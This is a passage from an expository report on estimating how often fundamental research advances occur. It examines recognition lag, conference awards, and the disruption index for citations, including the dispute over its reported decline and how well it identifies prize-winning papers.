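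Recognition may be faster in machine learning. Google built BERT on the transformer within about a year and a half. But we can't estimate the typical delay from recent successes, because they include only the advances that people recognised quickly. Any advance from 2017 that appears on a list in 2026 was recognised within nine years. Advances that take longer are still missing, so the average delay over the known cases will be too short.

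### A threshold that drifts

A forecaster can also overcount recent advances. People remember the details of recent work and forget comparable refinements from thirty years ago, so they tend to list smaller advances as they get closer to the present. In the following example, each advance is half the size of the one before, and the gaps between advances also shrink.

| Advance | Size | Time since the last one | Advances per unit of time | Progress per unit of time |
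|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1/16 | 1/5 | 5 | 0.31 |

A forecaster who counts all five advances sees them arrive five times as fast at the end as at the beginning. But progress per unit of time, an advance's size divided by the time it took, falls from 1 to about 0.31. If the pattern continued forever, the count would grow without limit, yet total progress would never reach 2. With a fixed threshold of 1/2, the forecaster would count only the first two advances.

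The obvious remedy is to set a minimum size for an advance and apply it to every period. This requires measuring size, and measurements made at publication can mislead because some gains look small at first and grow with scale. An easier check is to take the smallest recent entry on the list and search earlier decades for anything as large. For example, if the 2024 reasoning models count, then the LSTM, published in 1997, probably should too, but Alexander's list does not include it. Adding such entries removes some of the apparent acceleration.

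Recognition lag lowers the count of recent advances, and a threshold that drifts lower for recent work raises it, so the two errors may partly cancel out. A list can then have a plausible number of recent advances but include the wrong ones. Correcting only for lag would make the estimate worse, because the forecaster would scale up a count that includes entries that should not be there.

### Awards made at the time and awards made later

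Judgements made when a paper appears can't be influenced by hindsight, and they also record promising ideas that later had little effect. Computer science has many such judgements, because conference committees choose their best papers before anyone can see what effect they will have. Huang's *Best Paper Awards in Computer Science* collects these awards for 32 conferences, starting in 1996. Many conferences also give test-of-time awards, typically ten years after publication, and the Computer Vision Foundation publishes lists of both kinds of award for its field.

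The two kinds of award at NeurIPS went to quite different papers from the 2014 and 2015 conferences. *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Test of Time Paper Awards* (Belgrave, Fan and colleagues, 2024) named two papers from 2014. One introduced generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. The other used LSTMs to turn one sequence, such as an English sentence, into another. From the 2015 conference, NeurIPS (2025) chose Faster R-CNN, a method for finding objects in images in nearly real time, which other papers had by then cited more than 56,700 times.

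| Conference | Best papers, chosen that year | Test-of-time papers, chosen ten years later |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2014 | A* Sampling; a fast search method for large collections of data | Generative adversarial networks; sequence-to-sequence learning |
| NeurIPS 2015 | A theory of estimating the probabilities of rare items; a theory of learning in games | Faster R-CNN |

None of the four best papers won the later award. Three of the four were mainly theoretical or statistical, while the later winners had introduced methods that became widely used. But the lack of overlap is weak evidence that the original committees chose badly. Each conference had about 400 papers, so even if a best paper were twenty times as likely as any other to win the test-of-time award, there would be about a three in four chance that all three awards went to other papers. The transformer paper didn't win a best-paper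 award in 2017 either, and will first be eligible for the ten-year award in 2027.

Larger samples show that best-paper committees have some foresight. *Peer-Selected "Best Papers"* (Wainer, Eckmann and Rocha, 2015) found that a best paper at a computer science conference had more citations than another paper from the same conference with a probability of 0.72 in one database and 0.78 in another, where 0.5 would be chance. Of the best papers, 51% were among the most cited tenth at their conference. An earlier and smaller study by Bartneck and Hu had found no difference in citations, according to Community Data Science Collective's *Awards and citations at computing conferences*. Ordinary review scores may predict less. The chairs of NeurIPS 2014 found little correlation between reviewers' scores for accepted papers and the papers' later influence, according to *Conference Paper Choices Under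 Fire*. Papers in the most cited tenth are also much more common than fundamental advances. A conference with 400 papers has 40 in that tenth every year, and most years have no fundamental advance at all.

Test-of-time awards identify influential work better, but they reintroduce hindsight and depend on citations. Analytics India Magazine reports that the organisers of NeurIPS 2020 started from the 12 most cited papers of 2009 to 2011 and then asked 64 senior committee members to vote. According to *Go Wide, Go Deep* (2019), SIGIR, a conference on information retrieval, nominates each year's five most cited papers alongside suggestions from the community. A sleeping beauty, a paper whose citations come late, would have little chance under either procedure. The awards also mark advances of different sizes. ICLR (2025), another large machine-learning conference, gave its award to Adam, a rule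 for adjusting a network's weights during training. Adam is very widely used, but many people would call it a refinement rather than a fundamental advance.

Best-paper and test-of-time awards are most useful together. The share of best papers that later win a test-of-time award gives a rough estimate of how often ideas that impress experts go on to matter, which a list of successes cannot provide. This share is likely to be low, because the test-of-time award usually goes to only one or two papers from each conference.

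### Blind raters and waiting periods

When no judgement from the time survives, a forecaster can have old papers rated by people who don't know what became of them. *Proof of Time* (2026), a benchmark of this kind, froze the available evidence in January 2025 and scored judgements of newer language-processing papers against the awards and citations recorded by November. The freeze keeps later outcomes out of the evidence, but ten months is too short to identify a fundamental advance.

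For older papers, raters who are both blind and competent are hard to find. Anyone qualified to judge a 2017 paper on language models has heard of the transformer. Asking raters to ignore what they know is unlikely to work, given Fischhoff's second experiment, and Guilbault and colleagues found that the bias was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff concludes that warnings have no discernible effect but that helping people reconstruct past perspectives might reduce the bias. For machine learning, this could mean showing raters the reviews, benchmark scores and rival proposals from when a paper appeared before they judge it. This takes far more work than rating the paper alone, and there is still little evidence that it helps.

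It is simpler to set a waiting period and count only advances old enough for most of the field to have judged them. With a mean delay of ten years, the field takes 23 years to recognize 90% of advances, so a count made in December 2026 would have to stop in 2003, before deep learning took over the field. The coding rule above allows each method only five years. If the ten-year exponential delay also described adoption, the rule would find only 39% of advances from any period. The estimated rate would be too low, but the trend would be right as long as the delay stayed the same.

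The delay may well have shortened, since laboratories can now scale up a promising method quickly. If the mean delay fell from ten years to five, the share of advances that the rule detects would rise from 39% to 63%. The measured arrival rate would then rise by about 60%, even if researchers were making advances no more often than before.

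## Computing the disruption index, and the dispute over its decline

The lists of breakthroughs discussed so far depend on human judgement, which hindsight can bias. The disruption index is calculated from citations, so an analyst can apply it to millions of papers without first deciding which ones mattered. Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith introduced it for patents in 2017, and Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans applied it to scientific papers in 2019. It became widely known in 2023, when a study in *Nature* used it to argue that papers and patents had become much less disruptive over several decades. A forecaster who took this as a fact about breakthroughs might expect fewer of them. Critics attribute most of the measured decline to missing data and to changes in how scientists cite, and the dispute was still unresolved in October 2026.

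### How the index works

When a paper replaces earlier work, later authors should cite the new paper and stop citing what came before it. When a paper extends earlier work, later authors will usually cite both. To score a paper, known as the focal paper, an analyst finds every later paper within a set period that cites the focal paper or anything in its reference list, and sorts these later papers into three groups:

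- Nᵢ is the number that cite the focal paper but none of its references.
- Nⱼ is the number that cite the focal paper and at least one of its references.
- Nₖ is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the focal paper.

The disruption index is

D = (Nᵢ − Nⱼ) / (Nᵢ + Nⱼ + Nₖ).

Each later paper counts as +1 if it belongs to the first group, −1 if it is in the second and 0 if it is in the third, and D is the average of these values. D ranges from −1 for a paper that only consolidates earlier work to +1 for one that completely displaces it.

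Suppose 60 later papers cite only the focal paper, 20 cite it together with one of its references, and 120 cite a reference but not the focal paper. Then D = (60 − 20)/200 = 0.2. Without the 120 papers counted by Nₖ, the score would be 40/80 = 0.5, so including them reduces it by more than half. They belong in the formula because they are evidence that the older work is still in use.

In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (*Nature*, 2023), Park, Leahey and Funk give James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA a score of 0.62. It displaced Linus Pauling's triple-helix proposal, so later authors had little reason to cite Pauling. A 1965 paper by Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham on calculating electronic structure scores −0.22 because it applied existing theorems that people went on citing. Both papers led to Nobel Prizes, so a negative score doesn't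 mean that a paper was unimportant.

The index can give misleading scores to papers with few citations or no recorded references. Suppose only three later papers cite the focal paper, two without citing any of its references and one citing at least one of them, and Nₖ is zero. Then D = (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33, which is higher than the score of the paper above, which had 80 citations. If the database contains no references for a paper, Nⱼ and Nₖ are both zero, so a single citation gives it the highest possible score, D = Nᵢ/Nᵢ = 1. If such a paper has no citations either, the formula becomes 0/0 and D is undefined.

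### Choices the analyst makes

The first choice is the citation window, the period after publication in which citations count. Park and colleagues used five years. A short window limits the influence of hindsight and lets the analyst score fairly recent papers, but it misses "sleeping beauties," papers whose citations come late.

The score also depends on the database. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, quote another study that gave the Watson and Crick paper a score of 0.96 using Microsoft Academic Graph, whereas Park and colleagues gave it 0.62 using the Web of Science. Machine learning is difficult for any database to handle, because much of its work appears as preprints and conference papers, and citations to a single piece of work can be split between two versions.

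An analyst also has to decide whether to keep entries that have no references, with a score of 1, or exclude them as probable errors. The decision depends partly on whether the sample includes editorials and book reviews, which often cite nothing.

Researchers have proposed dozens of variants of the formula. The table applies the main types to the example above. It assumes that the focal paper has 30 references, while papers in its field average 40; that 5 of the 20 papers in Nⱼ cite at least five of the focal paper's references; and that scores for papers in the same journal and year have a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.06.

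| Variant | Change to the formula | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 0.20 |
| Without Nₖ | Drops Nₖ from the denominator | 0.50 |
| Threshold | Counts a paper in Nⱼ only if it cites at least five of the references | 0.30 |
| Normalised by paper | Subtracts the focal paper's number of references from Nₖ | 0.24 |
| Normalised by field | Subtracts the field's average number of references that year from Nₖ | 0.25 |
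| Standardised | Subtracts the mean for the journal and year, then divides by the standard deviation | 3.0 |

The standardised version can compare papers from different years, but it can't show whether science as a whole has become less disruptive, because it sets the average for every year to zero.

### The reported decline

Park and colleagues calculated D for 24.7 million Web of Science papers from 1945 to 2010 and for 3.9 million US patents from 1976 to 2010. They repeated the main analysis on four other collections with about 20 million papers, bringing the total to 45 million papers. Average scores fell in every field. The table gives the fields with the smallest and largest percentage falls.

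| Field | Average D at the start | Average D in 2010 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers, social sciences | 0.52 (1945) | 0.04 | 91.9% |
| Papers, physical sciences | 0.36 (1945) | 0 | 100% |
| Patents, computers and communications | 0.30 (1980) | 0.06 | 78.7% |
| Patents, drugs and medical | 0.38 (1980) | 0.03 | 91.5% |

Most of the fall came early. The averages for patents began to level off between 2000 and 2005.

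The researchers checked whether something other than a change in science could have produced the decline. It also appeared in the four other collections, in several variants of the index, in papers from *Nature*, *Science* and *PNAS*, and in papers reporting Nobel Prize-winning work. It remained after a regression that adjusted for the numbers of new papers, references and authors. They also shuffled the citations at random while preserving how many each paper made and received. Real papers scored lower than their shuffled counterparts, and by this measure the gap widened over time.

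Another check used the words in paper titles instead of citations. The number of different words divided by the total number of words fell by between 76.5% and 88%, depending on the field. Verbs such as "produce" and "determine" became less common, while "improve" and "enhance" became more common. The change in verbs is suggestive, but the ratio is weak evidence. It falls as almost any collection of text grows, because common words recur and new ones become rarer. Scientists published far more titles in 2010 than in 1945.

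### Missing references in papers

The first major criticism was *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024). It found that the plotting software used in the 2023 study had a bug that silently dropped the largest values from histograms. The published histograms therefore left out 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with a score of exactly 1, although the averages included them. When Holst and colleagues removed these entries, the decline almost disappeared for papers and became much smaller for patents.

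Holst and colleagues looked for the source of the perfect scores in SciSciNet, an open database of 39.9 million papers. Of the papers there with a score of 1, 97% had no recorded references. They then checked the original documents for random samples of 100 papers and 100 patents with no recorded references. The databases had missed existing references in 93% of the papers and 98% of the patents.

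Such gaps are more common in older records, and this alone can produce a decline. Suppose that 40% of the papers from an early year have no recorded references and score 1, while the rest average 0. The year's average is then 0.4. If better record-keeping later reduces the share to 3%, the average falls to 0.03, a drop of more than 90%, even though the research itself has not changed.

A small share of perfect scores can dominate the average. In *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, a reply to critics, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) report that 4.3% of the papers in their Web of Science data score a perfect 1 and that the average score is 0.040. The perfect scores contribute 0.043 to that average, so the other 95.7% of papers must average slightly below zero.

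Holst and colleagues also explain why the original checks did not reveal the problem. The regression assumed that the score changes smoothly with the number of references, but the score jumps to 1 at zero references. When they added a separate term for papers with no references, the share of the variation in scores that the regression explained rose from 15% to 95% for papers and from 10% to 52% for patents. In their data, a paper's score therefore depends almost entirely on whether the database recorded any references for it. The shuffling test could not reveal the error either, because a paper with no references before the shuffle still has none afterwards and still scores 1. The average score in the shuffled data falls almost exactly as it does in the real data.

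### Truncated patent records

Much of the missing information on patents was left out because Park and colleagues used records that begin in 1976. As Macher, Rutzer and Weder (2023) point out in *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents*, this excluded every citation to an older patent. One patent issued in 1980 cites 13 others, all from between 1958 and 1974, so it has no references in Park and colleagues' data. A patent issued in 2003 cites 11 others, all from 1987 or later, and the data include all of them.

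In the truncated records, 38% of patents from 1980 seem to cite nothing, compared with fewer than 2% in the complete records. Restoring the older citations lowers the average score for 1980 from 0.39 to 0.09 but hardly changes the scores for recent patents. Macher and colleagues calculate that truncation explains 88% of the reported decline from 1980 to 2010. They also cut off the records at 1986 and then at 1996. Each time, the average began high just after the new cutoff and then fell steeply, as it had in the original study. This is strong evidence that truncation causes the steep fall, since the fall moves with a cutoff they chose arbitrarily.

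### Longer reference lists

Petersen and colleagues argue that D would fall even with perfect data. They rewrite the formula as

D = D₀ / (1 + R), where D₀ = (Nᵢ − Nⱼ)/(Nᵢ + Nⱼ) and R = Nₖ/(Nᵢ + Nⱼ).

D₀ is the index calculated without Nₖ. In the worked example, D₀ is 0.5 and R is 120/80 = 1.5, so D is again 0.5/2.5 = 0.2. D₀ always lies between −1 and 1, but R has no upper limit. A later paper can cite the focal paper only once, but a longer reference list gives it more chances to cite one of the focal paper's references. R therefore grows roughly in proportion to the average length of reference lists, and D moves towards zero.

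They illustrate this with two papers that differ only in how often other papers cite one of their references. The first scores 0.69 and the second 0.45, which matches a case where Nᵢ = 10 and Nⱼ = 1 for both papers, and Nₖ is 2 for the first and 9 for the second. The median paper received 2 citations within five years in the 1980s and 9 in the 2000s, so a typical change in citation habits is enough to cut the score by 35%.

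Reference lists have grown by about 1.8% a year, which makes them 3.2 times as long after 65 years. If R rose from 1.5 by the same factor, the score in the worked example would fall from 0.2 to 0.09. Growth in R by this factor alone can't reduce any score by more than 69%, so it can't explain a fall of 92% or more. But longer lists also make it more likely that a paper citing the focal paper will cite one of the focal paper's references too, which raises Nⱼ and reduces D further.

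Petersen and colleagues tested the combined effect by simulating citation networks over 150 one-year periods. When reference lists kept growing at the observed rate, D fell about as much as Park and colleagues had reported, although the simulation did not represent the quality of ideas. When the lists stopped growing at 34 references, D stopped falling and began to rise. Petersen and colleagues also compared ordinary articles in *PNAS* with longer online-only ones, which went through the same review but had an average of 57 references instead of 41. The two groups' scores differed slightly in how far they lay from zero, and the difference in references accounted for all of that gap.

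A regression on 7.8 million articles from 1995 to 2015 showed almost no trend in disruption scores after adjusting for references, citations and team size. Scores rose slightly towards the end of the period, by 0.06 of a standard deviation relative to 1995. The data exclude the earlier postwar decades, when most of the reported decline took place. The adjustment may also remove part of a real change, because reference lists would grow longer if scientists now built on more earlier work than they used to.

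Machine learning is especially prone to this problem because so many papers cite the same few methods and datasets. If the paper in the worked example also cited a method that 30,000 other papers cited within the window, its score would fall from 0.2 to about 0.001, even though its own influence would be the same.

### The exchange in *Nature*

Holst and colleagues submitted their criticism to *Nature* in 2023, and the journal published it on 12 August 2026. The preprint's title called dataset artefacts "the hidden drivers" of the decline, but the published title says they "can partially drive" it. In a statement from VUB, the Brussels university where most of the team works, Vincent Ginis still said that "almost the entire decline" disappears after correction. He added that this shows only that the 2023 study is not a reliable basis for a conclusion, not that science is becoming more groundbreaking.

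Park, Leahey and Funk (2026) replied in the journal the same day. According to INSEAD, the business school where Michael Park works, they reran the analysis with the critics' own dataset, metric, exclusions and statistical model and still found a large and statistically significant decline. They also object to the critics' sample, in which one work in five is an editorial, an obituary, a book review or a children's book rather than research. Such works cite nothing by their nature, and the 2023 study had excluded them.

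In their 2025 reply, Park and colleagues report that, with the critics' extra term for papers without references, the predicted score falls by 0.082 for papers between 1945 and 2010 and by 0.155 for patents between 1980 and 2010. They call the fall for papers important because it is about as large as the gap between an average paper (0.040) and a Nobel-winning one (0.131). An increase of that size would also move a paper from the middle of the ranking to the 93rd percentile.

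These figures partly support both sides. The averages in the 2023 study fell by 0.36 in the physical sciences and 0.48 in the social sciences, so a decline of 0.082 is only about a fifth of the original. For patents, about half of the original decline remains, but that estimate still uses records that start in 1976, and its extra term corrects only for patents that lost all their references, not for those that lost some. The comparison with Nobel papers is less impressive than it sounds, because most scores are so close to zero that a tiny change can move a paper far up the ranking. Statistical significance also means little here, since even a trivial trend will be significant with tens of millions of papers.

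Park and colleagues have a better answer on data quality. In SciSciNet, 23.1% of works score 1, more than five times the share in the Web of Science. Of the 100 papers that the critics checked by hand, 48 are also in the Web of Science, which has the correct references for 45 of them. The other three were outside the 2023 sample. The finding that 93% of the 100 papers had missing references therefore cannot be extended to the original data. But this does not account for the critics' other result, that removing the works that score 1 from the Web of Science data almost eliminates the decline there too.

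Both sides accept that the histograms were wrong and that a work with no references scores 1 as soon as someone cites it. Both sides' regressions also still show some decline. They disagree about whether the decline is large enough to matter and whether works without references belong in the analysis. Park and colleagues say they included these works deliberately, because some founding patents in biotechnology cited no earlier patents. But one of their examples, a patent on inserting foreign genes into cells, scored 0.70 in the 2023 study. A patent with no references can't get that score, so the database must have recorded at least one reference for it.

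Outsiders can't easily settle the matter because the Web of Science is not open. The Economist reports that the critics say they reconstructed the original sample and confirmed their result, while Funk says they did it improperly. In *Disruption eruption*, Curry and Waltman (2026) decline to take sides and blame much of the confusion on the reliance on closed data. In October, Curry (2026) wrote in *Meta Morsels 3* that the dispute was "not yet fully resolved" but that he saw signs of a possible compromise. He quotes Funk as saying that citations are "kind of far from the thing that we really want to measure".

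Park and his co-authors also point to the wider literature. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies, most of which report a decline. Park, Leahey and Funk are among its co-authors. Many of the studies draw on the same few databases, so they are not 105 independent tests. The studies that don't use citation data are more informative. One analysed the text of US patents and found that their average disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. Others compared the features of cars or mobile phones and found that early models were the most disruptive. These comparisons may have their own truncation problem, because the first products in a dataset have no predecessors in it.

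Missing references and longer reference lists probably explain most of the fall in the original averages. A smaller decline may well be real, but the evidence does not show how much of it reflects a change in ideas.

### Average scores and the number of breakthroughs

Even if the whole decline were real, breakthroughs might not have become less frequent. The average score depends on the share of papers that are disruptive, while the number of disruptive papers per year is that share multiplied by the number of papers published that year. Petersen and colleagues estimate that the number of papers grows by 3.3% a year, or by a factor of about 8.5 over 65 years. In the following example, highly disruptive papers score 0.8 and all others score 0.

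| | Early year | 65 years later, same number | 65 years later, twice the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | 100,000 | 850,000 | 850,000 |
| Highly disruptive papers | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Average D | 0.0080 | 0.0009 | 0.0019 |
| Change in average D | – | −88% | −76% |

The average falls by 76% in the last column, although the number of highly disruptive papers published each year has doubled. The arrival rate of these papers has also fallen by 76% when measured per paper instead of per calendar year, so the choice of exposure matters here too.

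Park and colleagues found a pattern close to the middle column in their own data. The number of papers and patents with high scores stayed almost constant while the averages fell, which they call the "conservation" of highly disruptive work. After restoring the missing citations and counting citations to patent applications, Macher and colleagues found that the number of patents scoring above 0.75 more than doubled between 1980 and 2016. It rose nearly twentyfold in information technology and stayed about the same in mechanical engineering.

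Missing references can distort these counts as easily as they distort the averages. The 972,161 papers with a perfect score average about 15,000 a year from 1945 to 2010. If many of them are database errors, a steady number of high scores could partly reflect a steady number of errors. Even if all the scores were correct, 15,000 papers a year would be far too many to count as fundamental advances, so a forecaster would still need to know whether the highest scores identify real breakthroughs.

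The evidence on AI is mixed. The inventory by Wu and colleagues includes a study of 646,100 AI papers, in which average disruptiveness fell from 1950 to 2014 and then rose sharply as deep learning spread. Another study in the inventory found that AI patents became less disruptive over the past two decades in nearly every subcategory. The rise among papers after 2014 is consistent with deep learning displacing older methods, but the field was also growing quickly, and an influx of new authors who cited mainly recent papers would have raised the scores too.

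## Testing whether citation and text measures find breakthroughs

The disruption index would still be useful to a forecaster if its highest scores went to real breakthroughs, regardless of how its average has changed. Researchers test this by checking how a measure ranks papers that experts have already honoured among ordinary papers. They usually report the AUC, the probability that the measure ranks a randomly chosen honoured paper above a randomly chosen ordinary one. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The disruption index often does little better than chance on this test, while a simple citation count does well.

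### Eight indices and five sets of honoured papers

Zhou, Zhang and Bi (2026) make the most direct comparison in *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices*. They used 10,731,740 papers from 1990 to 2020, all with at least one citation. Three of their five sets contain papers associated with the Turing Award, the Lasker Awards for medicine and the Nobel Prizes. The other two contain milestone papers chosen by the *Physical Review* journals and work that *Science* named among its breakthroughs of the year. They scored every paper with the standard disruption index, D, and seven variants, including 1D, a new measure that Huang and Xie (2026) introduced in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*.

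| Honoured papers | Number | AUC of D | AUC of 1D | AUC of citation count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing Award | 35 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Lasker Awards | 196 | 0.31 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Nobel Prize | 63 | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.999 |
| *Physical Review* milestones | 51 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| *Science* breakthroughs | 247 | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Average of the five sets | – | 0.47 | 0.88 | 0.95 |

The citation count beat all eight indices on every set. An AUC is also the average share of other papers that rank below an honoured paper, so it can be converted into an average rank. On average, about 15,000 papers rank above a Nobel paper by citations. About 1.9 million papers rank above a Turing paper by citations, and about 4 million do by D.

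Citations therefore perform worst on the only computer science set, which is the closest to machine learning. With just 35 papers, sampling error could put the true AUC anywhere from about 0.74 to 0.91, but even the top of that range is below the other four results. Either of two things could explain the gap. Databases cover conferences, where computer scientists publish much of their work, less completely than journals. The computer science papers are also compared here with medical papers, which may collect citations faster.

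Zhou and colleagues set two main criteria for a useful index. Its AUC should exceed 0.5 on every set, and adding it to the citation count should raise the count's AUC by at least 1%. As secondary checks, they tested whether scores were independent of the length of the reference list, higher for original research than for review articles, and stable as a paper ages.

| Index | Average AUC | Above 0.5 on every set | Adds to citation count | Secondary checks passed |
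|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.47 | No | Turing set only | Reviews |
| D, counting only papers that share five references | 0.81 | Yes | No | Reviews, ageing |
| D without Nₖ | 0.58 | No | Turing set only | Reviews |
| D with both of these changes | 0.50 | No | Turing set only | Reviews |
| D without self-citations | 0.58 | No | Turing set only | Reviews |
| D, counting citation links instead of papers | 0.34 | No | Turing set only | Length, reviews |
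| ND, which divides Nₖ by the number of references and leaves Nⱼ out of the numerator | 0.83 | Yes | No | Length, ageing |
| 1D | 0.88 | Yes | No | Ageing |

No index met both main criteria. The check on ageing matters for studies of recent work because a paper's D score tends to rise as the paper gets older. More than 60% of papers had a higher score ten years after publication than after five. A forecaster who compares the current scores of papers from 2015 and 2021 will therefore tend to find the newer ones less disruptive, even if the two groups are equally disruptive at the same age.

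The second criterion is less conclusive than the first. Zhou and colleagues rescale the index and the citation count to run from 0 to 1 and take a weighted average. If the most cited paper has 100,000 citations, a paper with 1,000 gets only 0.01 on the rescaled count. A rise in D from 0 to 0.2 moves the rescaled index by 0.1, ten times as much, so the index dominates the average unless its weight is tiny. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a linear combination is just the simplest choice. A combination based on ranks or logarithms might make better use of D. But D raises the AUC on the Turing set only from 0.825 to 0.850, and this gain could be luck because the set has only 35 papers.

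They also warn that prizes do not measure disruption. They compare their test to expecting a fitness score for schoolchildren to identify future world champions. Prize-winning papers are also cited so heavily that an index has little room to improve on the citation count. They would rather test on highly disruptive papers below Nobel standard, which they suggest human annotators or a panel of language models could identify. This defends D as a possible measure of disruption, but it doesn't help a forecaster count fundamental advances, which correspond to the world champions in the comparison.

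Some of the citations came after the prize and partly because of it, and all of them took years to accumulate. So although citation counts matched experts' judgments of papers that were already famous, the test doesn't show that they can identify a breakthrough from the past year.

### Important papers with negative scores

D can do worse than chance because many important papers have negative scores. Most ordinary papers score very close to zero, so an important paper that extends earlier work falls below nearly all of them.

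*Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (Lin, Yang and Wu, 2026) found that 107 of 511 Nobel-winning papers (21%) had a negative D. Nobel papers were more than ten times as common as expected among highly disruptive papers and three to six times as common among strongly consolidating ones. When the researchers ranked papers by the size of D and ignored its sign, the AUC rose from 0.78 to 0.89. The size of D therefore helps to separate major papers from minor ones, and its sign may show whether a major paper is disruptive or consolidating.

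Their AUC of 0.78 for D is well above the 0.53 that Zhou and colleagues found for Nobel papers. Huang and Xie found 0.73. The periods covered may explain much of the difference. Zhou and colleagues used only papers from 1990 onwards, whereas the 511 Nobel papers span more than a century. In Huang and Xie's data, about half of the ordinary papers date from the 2010s. Older papers tend to have shorter reference lists, which raise D, so the age of the Nobel papers may explain part of the higher AUC. A fairer test would compare each honoured paper with others from the same field and year.

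Surveys of scientists have also given conflicting results. In *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement* (Lin, Li and Wu, 2025), 20 scholars nominated papers that had disrupted or consolidated their fields. The disruptive papers had an average D of 0.21, which is in the top 1% of all papers, and the consolidating ones averaged −0.011. D distinguished the two groups with an AUC of 0.83. But both groups contained only papers that a scholar could recall as important, and the interviewers had given the scholars examples of each kind. The survey supports D for sorting well-known papers into two types, which is much easier than finding such papers among millions.

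In *Is groundbreaking research disruptive?*, Leibel, Tekles and colleagues used a survey in which researchers in Norway judged their own work. The sample had 1,214 papers by 459 authors, who called 327 of the papers groundbreaking. These papers had a slightly but significantly lower D than the same authors' other papers, after adjusting for field, year, type of contribution and number of references. People are not impartial judges of their own papers, and these researchers called more than a quarter of theirs groundbreaking, so their standard was much lower than a fundamental advance requires. Even so, if D measured what researchers usually mean by groundbreaking, the papers they called groundbreaking should have had a higher D than their others.

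### Displacing the most cited reference

Lin, Li and Wu think people have misunderstood what D measures. They argue that it shows how far a paper displaces one particular predecessor, the most cited work in its reference list. The argument starts from the equation D = D₀/(1 + R), where D₀ is the index without Nₖ and R is Nₖ divided by the paper's own citations. Nₖ is roughly the total number of citations to all the paper's references. In a sample of 1,000 papers, the most cited reference received 40% of these citations on average, so the total is about 2.5 times that reference's citations. This gives

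D ≈ D₀ / (1 + 2.5b),

where b is the number of citations to the most cited reference divided by the number of citations to the paper itself. Lin and colleagues then drop the 2.5 from their final formula, which makes a difference. If D₀ is 0.5 and b is 1, the score is 0.14 with the 2.5 and 0.25 without it.

In 22 million papers with at least ten citations, the median b was 119, meaning that the typical paper's most cited reference had 119 times as many citations as the paper did. This is why most scores are close to zero. Only about 1% of papers had more citations than their most cited reference. A paper with a high D therefore usually has more citations than every famous work it cites, or cites no famous work.

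Some of their examples, such as Watson and Crick's paper on DNA, fit the idea of displacement well, but others do not. The 1983 paper on simulated annealing, a method for finding good solutions to complicated problems, scores 0.29, and its most cited reference is a 1953 paper on the Metropolis algorithm. Some later papers cite the 1983 paper and not the 1953 one, but simulated annealing did not replace the Metropolis algorithm. It uses that algorithm, and scientists still use the algorithm for many other purposes.

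Lin and colleagues also checked 49,077 highly cited papers with a D above 0.2. Of these, 52% were in the same field as their most cited reference, compared with the 1.4% expected if fields were chosen at random. Lin's team takes this as evidence that the new paper answers the same question as the old one. But scientists mostly cite work in their own field, so the percentage for ordinary papers would be a better baseline.

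### Scoring one reference at a time

Huang and Xie designed 1D to remove the penalty for long reference lists. They calculate a separate disruption score for each reference, as if it were the only one, and then average the scores:

1D = (1/n) × Σ dᵣ, where dᵣ = (Nᵢ − Nⱼ) / (Nᵢ + Nⱼ + Nₖ).

Here n is the number of references, and the three counts are made for reference r alone. On their data, 1D had an AUC of at least 0.94 on all six sets of honoured papers, while D ranged from 0.26 to 0.79. For Turing Award papers, 1D scored 0.94 and D scored 0.79, although only 38 of the 79 papers met their data requirements. For 276 papers that won computer science test-of-time awards, 1D scored 0.94 and D scored 0.55.

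Lin, Yang and Wu replied within weeks that 1D makes nearly every important paper look disruptive. Wu was defending a measure he had helped to introduce, but the reply includes a mathematical argument that anyone can check. A reference gives a negative score only if more than half of the papers citing the focal paper also cite that reference. Such a reference must therefore have more than half as many citations as the focal paper. Most references have far fewer citations than a famous paper does, so they give it positive scores.

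For example, a paper might have 100 citations and ten references. One reference is a landmark, cited by 80 of the 100 citing papers and by 20 outside papers that don't cite the paper itself. Its score is (20 − 80)/120 = −0.5. Each of the other nine references is cited by two of those 80 papers and by ten outside papers, so each scores (98 − 2)/110 = 0.87. The average, 1D, is 0.74. If no outside paper cites more than one of the references, the standard D is (20 − 80)/210 = −0.29. The paper plainly builds on the landmark, but 1D is positive because it gives each of the nine minor references as much weight as the landmark.

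This happens with real papers too. In 1995, soon after one team made a Bose–Einstein condensate (a state of matter that occurs at extremely low temperatures) from rubidium atoms, another team made one from sodium atoms. The sodium paper has a D of −0.55 and a 1D of +0.61. Of the 107 Nobel papers with a negative D, 106 have a positive 1D.

The same property ties 1D closely to citation counts. For a paper with 10,000 citations, only references with more than 5,000 can lower the average below zero, and references with very few citations score close to 1. Huang and Xie showed that reference list length could not explain their high AUCs, but citation counts are a more likely explanation. When Zhou and colleagues added 1D to citation counts, the AUC did not improve on four of their five sets and rose by 0.005 on the other. The test-of-time result is also weaker than it looks, because the selection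 for some of those awards starts from a list of the most cited papers.

Each side is partly right about reference lists. Huang and Xie shuffled the links in the citation network, which destroys any information about ideas, and D still fell with longer lists, by about 85% as much as before. Lin, Yang and Wu found no consistent trend in D among papers with the same team size, but found that 1D rises with the number of references. Zhou and colleagues found both problems in their data, with a stronger correlation for 1D.

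### Using the whole citation network

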